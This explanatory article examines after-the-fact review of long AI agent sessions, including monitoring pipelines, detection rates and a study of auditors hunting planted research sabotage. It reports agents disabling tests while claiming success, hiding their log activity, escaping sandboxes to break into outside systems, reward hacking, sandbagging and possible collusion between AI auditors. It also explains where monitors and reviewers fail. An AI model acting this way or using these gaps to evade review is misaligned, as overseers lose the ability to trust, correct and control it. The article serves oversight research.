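# Human review of long AI agent sessions after they end

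## What an agent session leaves behind and how people review it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results and chooses its next step. Agents now work for hours or days without a person watching. A session is one continuous stretch of this work, from the instruction to the final output. People often learn what happened in a session only after it ends, by going through the records. This practice is called review after the event, and AI companies also call it offline or asynchronous monitoring. In live intervention, by contrast, a person or a program blocks, pauses or redirects the agent before an action runs or while the session continues.

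Sessions can be very long. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent an empty code repository and full access, and asked it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

Suppose a developer asks an agent at six in the evening to move a small firm's payment code to a new software library, then goes home. By eight the next morning, the agent has produced a finished change of 2,000 lines, a closing message saying that the work is complete and all tests pass, and a transcript that would take days to read. Around three in the morning, the agent switched off a test that kept failing, so the closing message is true but misleading. Whether the developer finds out depends on which records they open.

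### What each record holds

The closing message is the quickest thing to read but the weakest evidence, because it contains only what the agent put into it. A polished end product has the same weakness. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper on software for reading long agent runs, points out that the finished manuscript of an automated research project can conceal fabricated data, invented citations and deep misunderstandings.

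A diff shows the lines that a change adds, removes or alters in a set of files. In the payment case, it shows the disabled test as one altered line among 2,000. It omits anything that never became part of the files, such as the approaches the agent tried and dropped, the commands it ran, and the data it sent somewhere or deleted from a live database.

The transcript is the fullest record of an agent session. It can contain the instructions, the model's responses, its tool calls and their results, timestamps, token counts and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). It still has gaps, and long sessions make them worse. In a research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the main agent handed work to sub-agents 79 times. That delegated work produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, which a reviewer would have missed by reading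 only the main agent's thread. The run also went through eight context compactions, in which the software replaced the agent's earlier history with a shorter version because a model can take in only so much text at once. After each compaction, the agent worked from the shortened version, so a reviewer has to keep track of what it could still see.

Someone also decides what goes into a transcript. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had a human researcher secretly sabotage AI safety experiments and asked auditors to find the damage. Their logs recorded file changes and terminal commands, including commands run by the researcher's coding agents, but not the researcher's conversations with those agents.

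Some transcripts include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Reviewers may be tempted to rely on it because it appears to show why the agent acted as it did. In the payment case, it might include a remark that the failing test was unreliable anyway. Dubois and colleagues note that whether reviewers can see the chain of thought depends on the model and the setup. Outside customers may also receive an altered version of related text. The security blog rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase much of what its Fable 5 model writes between tool calls, to stop competitors from training on it. Even unaltered reasoning can mislead reviewers. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping the chain of thought for investigators but warn that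 it does not always match the reasoning that produces a model's actions.

System and network logs are useful mainly because they come from the machines the agent works on, not from the agent. They can show file operations, logins and outgoing connections. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI found out because its monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. These logs don't record why an agent acted, however, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a connection to an unfamiliar address was an attack or a routine download.

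People can review a session only if someone kept the records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

### From record to response

In the payment case, one developer may do the whole review in a morning. A company that runs many agents needs a process. Anthropic described its own in some detail in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were already using widely.

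Anthropic's pipeline records most internal agent use, but not all of it. A monitor, itself a Claude model, then reads the stored activity and flags what looks suspicious. One version of the monitor sees only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and another also sees the prompts. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and condenses the remaining flags through layers of summaries to highlight the most worrying actions. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week by hand and escalate whatever still worries them, either for a further check or to someone who can act on it.

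Anthropic's response starts with a report on its internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating. They may undo the agent's action, look for similar ones and undo those too, tighten security or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic had not tested how well these investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour, but was less sure about subtle cases without clear evidence.

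A bad session must pass every one of these steps before anyone acts on it, and a person can wrongly discard it as easily as a filter can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives. Those flags were for faulty training environments, not agent sessions, but the reviewers' job was much the same.

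Other AI companies may well do something similar, but little is public. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found published information only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful behaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish their detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond.

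Evaluators, the organisations and teams that measure what models can do, read transcripts partly to check that their results are valid. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using transcript tools to find cases where a model cheated on a test, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't reflect the model's ability. Evaluators don't always review every transcript either. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

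Firms that deploy coding agents can use code review, an existing practice in which a colleague reads a proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main code. The agent's session is over by then, but the new code has not yet taken effect, so a reviewer can still stop a bad change, but not anything the agent already did during the session. However, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests accepted by fairly established projects in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The sample is small, and a developer may have read a change without leaving a record there.

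### Noticing, identifying and judging intent

"Catching" a problem can mean noticing that something is off, identifying the fault, or judging whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. The developer might notice that something is off because the software ran 412 tests yesterday and 411 today. To identify the fault, they would have to work out which test is missing and what it guarded against. That still wouldn't establish the agent's intent, because it could have disabled the test by mistake, as a shortcut, or to deceive someone.

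Shenoy and colleagues scored the first two of these separately. Auditors estimated, as a percentage, how likely it was that a research project had been sabotaged. They also had five guesses at the exact mechanism, each with a proposed fix, and full credit required a diagnosis precise enough that the fix would have solved the problem. An auditor could therefore correctly suspect sabotage but misidentify the mechanism. The percentage also involved some judgement of intent, because the study defined sabotage as a deliberate action that leads to a wrong main result, and honest researchers make mistakes too.

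Reviewers can find it hard to determine a model's intent even with every tool available. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, largely because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. In a later assessment, it withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

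Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of evidence from experiments. The worst session involved a model named Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed the tool results from that session one at a time, without context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also re-ran the session from chosen points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that its target might be real, but mostly carried on. It gave up its original route only when told outright that a host was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A reviewer who has only the transcript is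 much less able to determine whether a model had that awareness.

### Accidents, rule-breaking and concealed sabotage

People tend to notice accidents easily from their effects. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this, and probably never will, because no monitoring record exists.

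Agents that break rules to complete a task, as with the disabled test, attract less notice. The Mythos 5 session is an extreme example. The model published software containing hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most add-on code for Python, and used leaked credentials to get into a security company's live database. All of this was in the transcript, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide it. Anyone who reads the relevant part of a transcript can see this sort of conduct, but it may do no damage that the agent's own user would feel, and the reasoning beside it often contains an excuse.

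Sabotage means deliberately making work fail or mislead while appearing to act in good faith. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur worked on an experiment testing whether training data can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The saboteur left out an available technique, so that the experiment wrongly came out negative, and trained on 10,000 examples where the honest version had used 20,000. Either choice could look like slight carelessness. The session contains no forbidden command or visible failure, so the reviewer has to know what a good researcher would have done. A human played the saboteur because current models cannot carry out all such research alone and do not appear to sabotage it of their own accord, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming.

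These categories overlap because an agent can hide what it did without having a hidden agenda. The agent in the AISI test that edited its earlier activity was still pursuing its assigned challenge. Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up.

### Measuring how well a check works

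Researchers use a few rates to describe monitors and reviewers. To define these rates, suppose a firm runs 1,000 agent sessions, of which 20 are bad, and a monitor flags 65 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, 20 out of 1,000 or 2%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, 16 out of 20 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, 49 out of 980 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, 16 out of 65 or about 25%, so a reviewer will find about three harmless sessions for every bad one.

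Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 sessions were bad, the same monitor would raise 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, for a precision of 94%. If only two were bad, precision would fall to about 3%. This matters because tests often contain far more bad cases than real use does. Auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues knew that each project had an even chance of being sabotaged. The researchers calculated that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the projects they rated above 50% would be sabotaged.

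Many monitors and human auditors give a suspicion score rather than a yes or no. Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which a session is flagged, and lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

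The table gives 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the monitor's only scores are flagged and not flagged, it ranks 16 × 931 = 14,896 pairs correctly and ties on 4,508. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (14,896 + 2,254) / 19,600, or 0.875. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a monitor can reach 0.875 while three-quarters of its flags are false.

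## Four views of what review after the event is worth

Even when companies know a check's error rates, they have to decide how much to depend on it. Some people think review after the event is a workable safeguard. Others want most of the protection to come from stopping agents before they act, and others want AI auditors to do most of the reading. Critics of human oversight doubt that any of this helps when the people responsible lack the means to do the job. Few people hold only one of these views. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both review sessions afterwards, block some actions in real time and use AI models for much of the reading.

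### Review afterwards as a workable safeguard

Anthropic makes its fullest case for review in its risk reports, which assess how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and what might prevent it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4, partly because they doubted the model could reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

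This argument works even if reviewers miss most harmful sessions. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten separate sessions, and reviewers have a 30% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the whole plan goes unnoticed with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, compared with 70% for a plan that needs only one session. Review is then much more likely to catch a long scheme than a single act. But this result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If reviewers miss one session because they don't recognise the method, they will probably miss the other nine for the same reason.

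Anthropic also uses several kinds of monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report lists automated offline monitoring of its coding agent, security monitoring, checks on pull requests, and the informal monitoring that staff do by using the models every day. Someone who misses a problem in the transcript may still notice it in the code or when a system starts to malfunction.

The case for later review also depends on being able to repair the damage. In the payment example, the developer can switch the test back on, fix any problem it was meant to catch and check the transactions from the days in between, so the delay does limited harm. If the agent had sent the customer database to a stranger, discovering it later would not undo the leak.

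Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. For most kinds of misbehaviour inside the company, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably contain catastrophic harm of either sort. It is less confident about a model that is broadly misaligned without anyone noticing. The report also has a separate argument about diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. This is hard for reviewers to detect because each session may contain little evidence of it.

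A reviewer who comes in afterwards can see what an action led to, which even a live monitor that takes account of everything so far cannot. In May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in an internal software store asking other agents to upload it. According to OpenAI, agents had legitimate credentials for that store. A live check of that action alone would have shown an agent saving a small file to a service it was allowed to use. The note became much more worrying once other agents found it, left their own and turned the store into a shared message board.

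Later review also leaves the agent free to work. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, are sceptical of much human oversight, but they accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Automated live checks can also reduce that value by interrupting harmless work. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 harmless tool calls overnight, and a live check wrongly ends the task on one in every 1,000 such calls. The chance that the agent works until morning without being wrongly stopped is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. A later reviewer with the same error rate would waste some time on false alarms, but the agent would have finished the work.

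Finally, supporters argue that each problem reviewers find can help prevent many later ones. Anthropic gives an example from February 2026, when it was training Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. These episodes occurred in training, not in work for a user, but reviewers of ordinary sessions can use their findings in training in the same way.

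Anthropic tested part of this reasoning by training a model on 80 environments it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, the trained model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This result supports the idea that finding and fixing flawed environments prevents worse conduct later, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws reviewers find.

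Using discoveries in training can also make later review harder. If a company penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may stop writing that reasoning down but behave the same way. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. Fixing a flawed training environment is safer than penalising what the model wrote, because it removes the reason to cheat without teaching the model to hide its reasoning.

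OpenAI is similarly confident about monitoring its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. That is encouraging for conspicuous misbehaviour, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison would leave out any subtle act that both they and the monitor missed. The same article adds that a faster system could eventually check actions before agents take them, so later review may partly be a step towards that.

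### Stopping the agent before it acts

The case for live intervention became much more pressing in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and although Hugging Face could replace its passwords, nobody could undo the copying.

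Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of slower discovery. The company searched old transcripts and found several cases of its models entering real systems, including one from January that it discovered only in August. Supporters of later review can point out that the search worked, but the news came about seven months late for the owners of the system that Claude entered in January.

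Both companies announced stronger live controls that August. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts activity into categories, to recognise when an agent is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who decides what to do next.

OpenAI described a system that leaves more to people. Monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on call cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. They therefore need evidence to let the agent continue, whereas in ordinary review people usually treat a session as harmless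 until someone shows otherwise.

Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after a monitor detects the problem. Stopping it then counts as live intervention because the session is still running, but the harmful action may already have happened. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page. It already offers a stricter check, called auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

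OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and that in preliminary experiments auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are good results, but they concern an incident the company already understood in detail, so they are weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different.

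Live monitors need a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, meaning the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. If an agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Violations are easiest to detect when the boundary is firm, such as a ban on internet access. It's harder to judge whether disabling one unreliable test falls within an instruction to move some payment code to a new library.

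Intervening during training can also teach a model to evade the monitor. If the model earns a reward for completing a task and nothing when a monitor stops it, training may favour methods that complete the task without setting off the monitor, including harmful ones. Anthropic changed the version of its classifier that it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Reviewing sessions later doesn't create that incentive if the reviewers leave the rewards alone.

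Some policy analysts want the whole field to shift toward live oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of its models before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute wants more emphasis on staged deployment, live data about what models are doing, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to continue. This is a strong argument for monitoring agents at work, but it doesn't establish how much of that monitoring has to be live.

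Neither company has given up later review. In the month it announced its blocking classifier, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It makes sense to use live controls for actions that nobody can undo and later review for patterns that take time to show. But someone still has to interpret a live alert correctly. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff investigated, found the message board and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

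### AI auditors that do most of the reading

Agents produce far more text than people can read, and AI models are the obvious candidates to read it. Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment gives this view some support, since the best AI auditors probably found more of the planted faults than the human auditors did. They argue that AI could do better still at scale. A company could run many independent audits of the same project, each covering the full history, including intermediate results and experiments the researcher later abandoned. A human expert would need many hours to do the same.

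Repeated audits are useful because auditors notice different things. One may check the statistics carefully and miss a bad choice of training method, while another does the reverse. A second opinion from a human expert takes up a working day, whereas one from an AI auditor requires more computing, which a company can usually buy more easily than it can hire another experienced safety researcher.

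Shenoy and colleagues are cautious about what this can do today. The AI auditors missed many faults, and their accuracy would not be good enough where sabotage is rare. The researchers also warn that relying more on AI auditors creates another safety problem. People must either be able to trust the auditors or design the system to remain safe when an auditor is not fully trustworthy.

The worry is clearest when the auditor is the same model as the agent. The two may share blind spots, so the auditor may miss the agent's mistakes. In a worse case, a model with hidden aims might recognise them in another copy's work and not report them. The agent could also plant text in its files to influence any model that reads them later.

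Using several different models helps with some of this. OpenAI, for instance, checks its internal coding sessions more than once, using different monitors that include older models. A company can also mix synthetic attacks into the real sessions and count how many the auditor reports. An auditor that misses them is inadequate, but even one that reports them all might behave differently on real cases if it could tell which ones were planted.

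Reviewers could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on an auditor's opinion. Shenoy and colleagues suggest rerunning important experiments under slightly different conditions, because a saboteur would have to keep the false result plausible in every version. They also suggest changing what a model believes about the likely outcome and seeing whether its research choices shift to match. Both are proposals for future work.

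In most versions of this view, people still decide which of the AI's findings are correct and what to do about them. Shenoy and colleagues don't assign people that role, but Anthropic's pipeline for internal sessions already works roughly this way. The arrangement makes sense if checking a finding is much easier than making it, which is often true of an obvious fault. Once an auditor points to the disabled test, the developer can confirm it in a minute.

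The advantage shrinks when the faults are subtle. When Shenoy and colleagues combined the findings from several audits, they assumed someone could pick out the correct diagnoses but did not test a method for doing so. That person might face three plausible explanations of why an experiment failed, two of them wrong. Choosing between them could require much of the work that the AI auditor was supposed to save.

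Adjudicators can also run out of time. In spring 2026, automated systems checked Anthropic's training environments and a person decided each flagged case. The company was creating environments so quickly that cheating and faulty set-ups began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. It froze changes for roughly a month and rebuilt the process, flagging more than 10% of the environments in doing so. Most companies could not pause their agents for a month each time they had a backlog of flags.

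### Oversight without the means to oversee

Critics of human oversight start from the reviewer's position. The developer in the payment example had far more to read than one morning allowed. When the developer approves the agent's work anyway, the firm can record that a human reviewed it, and if customers' payments then fail, the developer's name is on the approval.

Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures that others helped to cause, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, but its main argument is about how companies design and sell agents.

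Someone who gives an agent a goal also hands over many decisions about how to reach it. Passi and Singh call this delegated discretion. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. They cite the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. In testing, when its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who saw only the final result would not know that it had tried to get round the experimenter's time limit.

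Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires a person to know enough about what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to concentrate on intervention, providing pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options. When OpenAI launched an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". But users who can't tell what the agent has done can't know when to pause it.

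Improving the agent may make this harder, because someone who has approved 200 good sessions in a row will probably read the next one less carefully than someone who finds a mistake every day. Passi and Singh therefore argue that agents need deliberate points of friction, where the user has a real chance to inspect or redirect the work. This conflicts with how companies market agents, since they largely promote how little attention agents need.

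Ben Green, the legal scholar and policy researcher most often associated with the broader argument, examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed tools. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the decision. Green was writing about government decisions, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply to coding agents, because a company that relies on human review can test whether its reviewers find anything.

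*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that review by specialist teams at AI companies is not enough either, although their expertise, access to the records and power to stop a model would seem to place them much better than ordinary users. A researcher reading a transcript might see only odd behaviour, a security team only suspicious use of passwords, and the people running a service only a crash. At OpenAI, some responders knew about the agents' message board in June, but those leading the response to the July outage did not. They repaired the service and the evaluations resumed.

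Adding reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Singh points out that each could have understood one task correctly and still missed how a discovery in it affected the others. Singh also cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who described in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster how earlier decisions to carry on became reasons to accept further problems. To prevent this, Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to consider the findings of research and security staff before work restarts. The team would need the power to refuse a restart, and OpenAI would have to record its reasons for any decision to go ahead.

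These critics would keep review. Passi and Singh think auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and setting an agent's limits in advance are all necessary, though each has weaknesses. They want the companies that build agents to make the records easier to follow, and the organisations that use them to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Their argument is most persuasive about ordinary users who approve an agent's actions by clicking a button. It's less clear how much knowledge or control reviewers would need to satisfy them, so it's hard to say when a well-funded review team has done enough.

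### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about what people can find in the full record. Review works as a safeguard only if harmful conduct leaves signs that a competent reader will recognise. Honest mistakes can look much like harmful conduct, though Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience in AI safety research might do significantly better. If even those auditors struggle, having AI read the record solves only part of the problem, because the people who judge its findings will have trouble recognising a correct one.

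Hardly anyone reads the full record. Reviewers look at diffs, summaries and the results of transcript searches, and the views differ on whether these shortcuts keep the evidence that matters. The advantage of seeing a whole session largely disappears if the reviewer sees only a summary of it. Critics of human oversight can't avoid shortcuts either. Passi and Singh recommend selective cues, suited to the user and the task, because a complete trace can overwhelm people, but a person or a model still has to choose those cues.

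Another dispute is about how much automated monitors pass on to people. This question also applies to live intervention, since a monitor that doesn't detect a dangerous action will neither block it nor flag it for later review. However, the two uses call for different thresholds. A company may accept many false alarms in a queue that researchers read during the week, but far fewer from a system that stops work at every alarm. A live monitor may therefore let through borderline cases that the same monitor, set more sensitively, would have passed to a reviewer.

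The views also differ on whether findings come in time. The next morning may be soon enough to discover a disabled test, but even one minute may be too late for a leaked database. Supporters of live intervention want to shorten the time before someone notices, but Singh is at least as concerned about what happens after that. OpenAI's staff found the message board two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, early enough to stop the evaluation if someone with the authority to do so had understood what the board meant.

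## Whether people can find deliberate sabotage in a full record

Most reviewers have too little time and see only part of the record, so their failures are poor evidence of what a careful reader could find. Shenoy and colleagues removed most of these limits. Their auditors had nearly the whole history of each research project, free computing and help from AI models, and knew that about half of the projects contained sabotage. They still could not reliably tell the sabotaged projects from the honest ones.

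### How the auditing game worked

Organisers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, picked ten research questions that colleagues had proposed. One was whether prompting a model to take on another model's identity changes how it behaves. Each project started from scratch, so neither the auditors nor their AI assistants could look up the right answer in published work.

One researcher, standing in for a capable AI, first did all ten projects honestly and wrote a report on each. The researcher then redid nine of them, this time trying to reach a wrong main conclusion, and made two sabotaged versions for three of the nine. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones.

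The sabotaged records contained 33 planted faults. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, meaning that they would badly distort the main conclusion if left uncorrected. The other 16 did lesser damage, such as wasting budget or weakening a secondary result. The auditors' instructions listed the broad types to look for: poor experimental design, bugs in the code, misleading presentation of results, and work that answers a different question from the one set.

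Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, 55 on sabotaged records and 49 on honest ones. Each record got three to six audits, and no auditor saw two versions of the same project. Auditors had 90 minutes of active work for each audit. The clock stopped while they wrote up their findings or waited for an experiment or an AI agent to finish, so the total effort behind an audit could be much larger.

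The auditors worked from the researcher's report, code, results and logs. They also received two audits of the same record by Claude Opus 4.8 and could use any AI agent released by June 1, 2026. They could rerun the code or design new experiments at no charge. Of the 93 audits for which they described their methods, just over half involved rerunning or reanalysing something. After each audit, the auditor learned the truth about the project, which real reviewers rarely do.

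### What auditors found in 90 minutes

By the end, auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so auditors as a group might be no better than guessing or might be moderately useful. The interval is wide because there were only ten projects and the same people audited several of them.

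More time may have helped a little. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, but the interval for the overall change runs from −0.13 to 0.24, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The auditors' probability estimates were also poor. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for sabotage, 0 for honest work), was 0.264. Lower scores are better, so this was slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time without reading the record.

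The auditors did even worse at identifying what was wrong. Across the 55 audits of sabotaged projects, they had 155 chances to identify a fault, counting each fault once per audit. They fully identified the fault in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 (9%) and missed it in 114 (74%). In 32 of the 55 audits, the auditor didn't identify any major fault, even in part. For 16 of the 33 faults, no human auditor identified even part of the problem.

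Finding one fault did not show whether others remained. In one project, all five auditors identified a badly chosen training setting within half an hour, probably because a mistake the saboteur made late in the work drew attention to it. None found the project's other two major faults. A company that fixed the training setting might then have trusted a result that was still wrong.

Some auditors also dropped a correct diagnosis. Of the 22 full identifications at 30 minutes, only 13 remained at 90 minutes. Inconsistent grading may explain some of this, but people can also abandon a correct idea when they find many others in the record. Auditors' confidence was little help in telling correct ideas from incorrect ones. On sabotaged projects, they gave a median confidence of 30% to proposed fixes that matched a planted fault and 20% to those that didn't.

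Shenoy and colleagues had AI models rate how far each sabotaged report departed from the honest one, and found almost no correlation (0.10) between that rating and how suspicious the human auditors were. With only 12 sabotaged records, the study could have missed a real relationship, but its results give reviewers no reason to count on large distortions being easier to notice.

### Pooled audits and AI auditors

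Shenoy and colleagues scored human audits on how well they diagnosed the faults, giving half credit for a partial diagnosis. A single audit scored 21.9% on average across all the faults. Taking the better diagnosis from two audits raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best from all the human audits of a record raised it to 47.0%.

Several people reviewing briefly may also do better than one person reviewing for longer. For major faults, three 30-minute reports together scored 39.0%, against 25.2% for one 90-minute report. But the researchers calculated this comparison afterwards, from audits that everyone knew would last 90 minutes. A real team would also have to pick out the right diagnoses from the 15 in three reports, and only about a quarter of the human proposals on sabotaged projects matched a planted fault.

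The same researchers tested nine AI models as independent auditors. Each model wrote two reports on every record, each under a different set of instructions. The models could not run experiments, did not see the Opus audits and got no feedback. The best three still scored higher than the humans.

| Auditor | Faults fully identified | Score with half credit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 17.4% | 21.9% | 0.59 |
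| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.8% | 32.6% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 0.73 |

These gaps are uncertain. Fable 5.1 fully identified 14.4 percentage points more of the faults than the humans did, but the 95% interval runs from 6.0 points worse to 33.9 points better. The intervals for the other two models also include zero, as do all three models' intervals for AUROC. When the researchers resampled the ten projects, each model beat the humans on the half-credit score in at least 94% of the resamples, and on AUROC in 73% to 95%, depending on the model. The best models are therefore probably better than these auditors at naming faults, but it is less clear that they are better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

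The humans had AI help, so the results don't cleanly compare people with machines. That help came only from models released by June 1, which excluded both Astra and Fable 5.1, and people working with those models might have done better. The AI auditors' lead doesn't seem to come from tuning their instructions to the test projects. The researchers developed those instructions on the first four projects, and with those four excluded, the AUROC was 0.51 for humans, 0.75 for Astra and 0.79 for Fable 5.1.

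Pairing the best model with a person who worked for 90 minutes helped about as much as running the model a second time. One human report and one Fable 5.1 report together scored 52.0% on major faults, while two Fable 5.1 reports scored 55.9%. Humans and models missed somewhat different faults. The three best models fully identified three faults that no human had identified even in part, and humans fully identified one that all nine models missed.

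A weak model would not have this advantage as an auditor. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 11.8% on major faults, less than half the human figure. Among the nine models, those with greater general capability tended to identify faults better, so newer models may improve on these results. But all the human and AI reports together left 13 of the 33 faults without a full diagnosis, including five major faults that no human or model identified even in part.

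### The sabotage its author expected to be hardest to find

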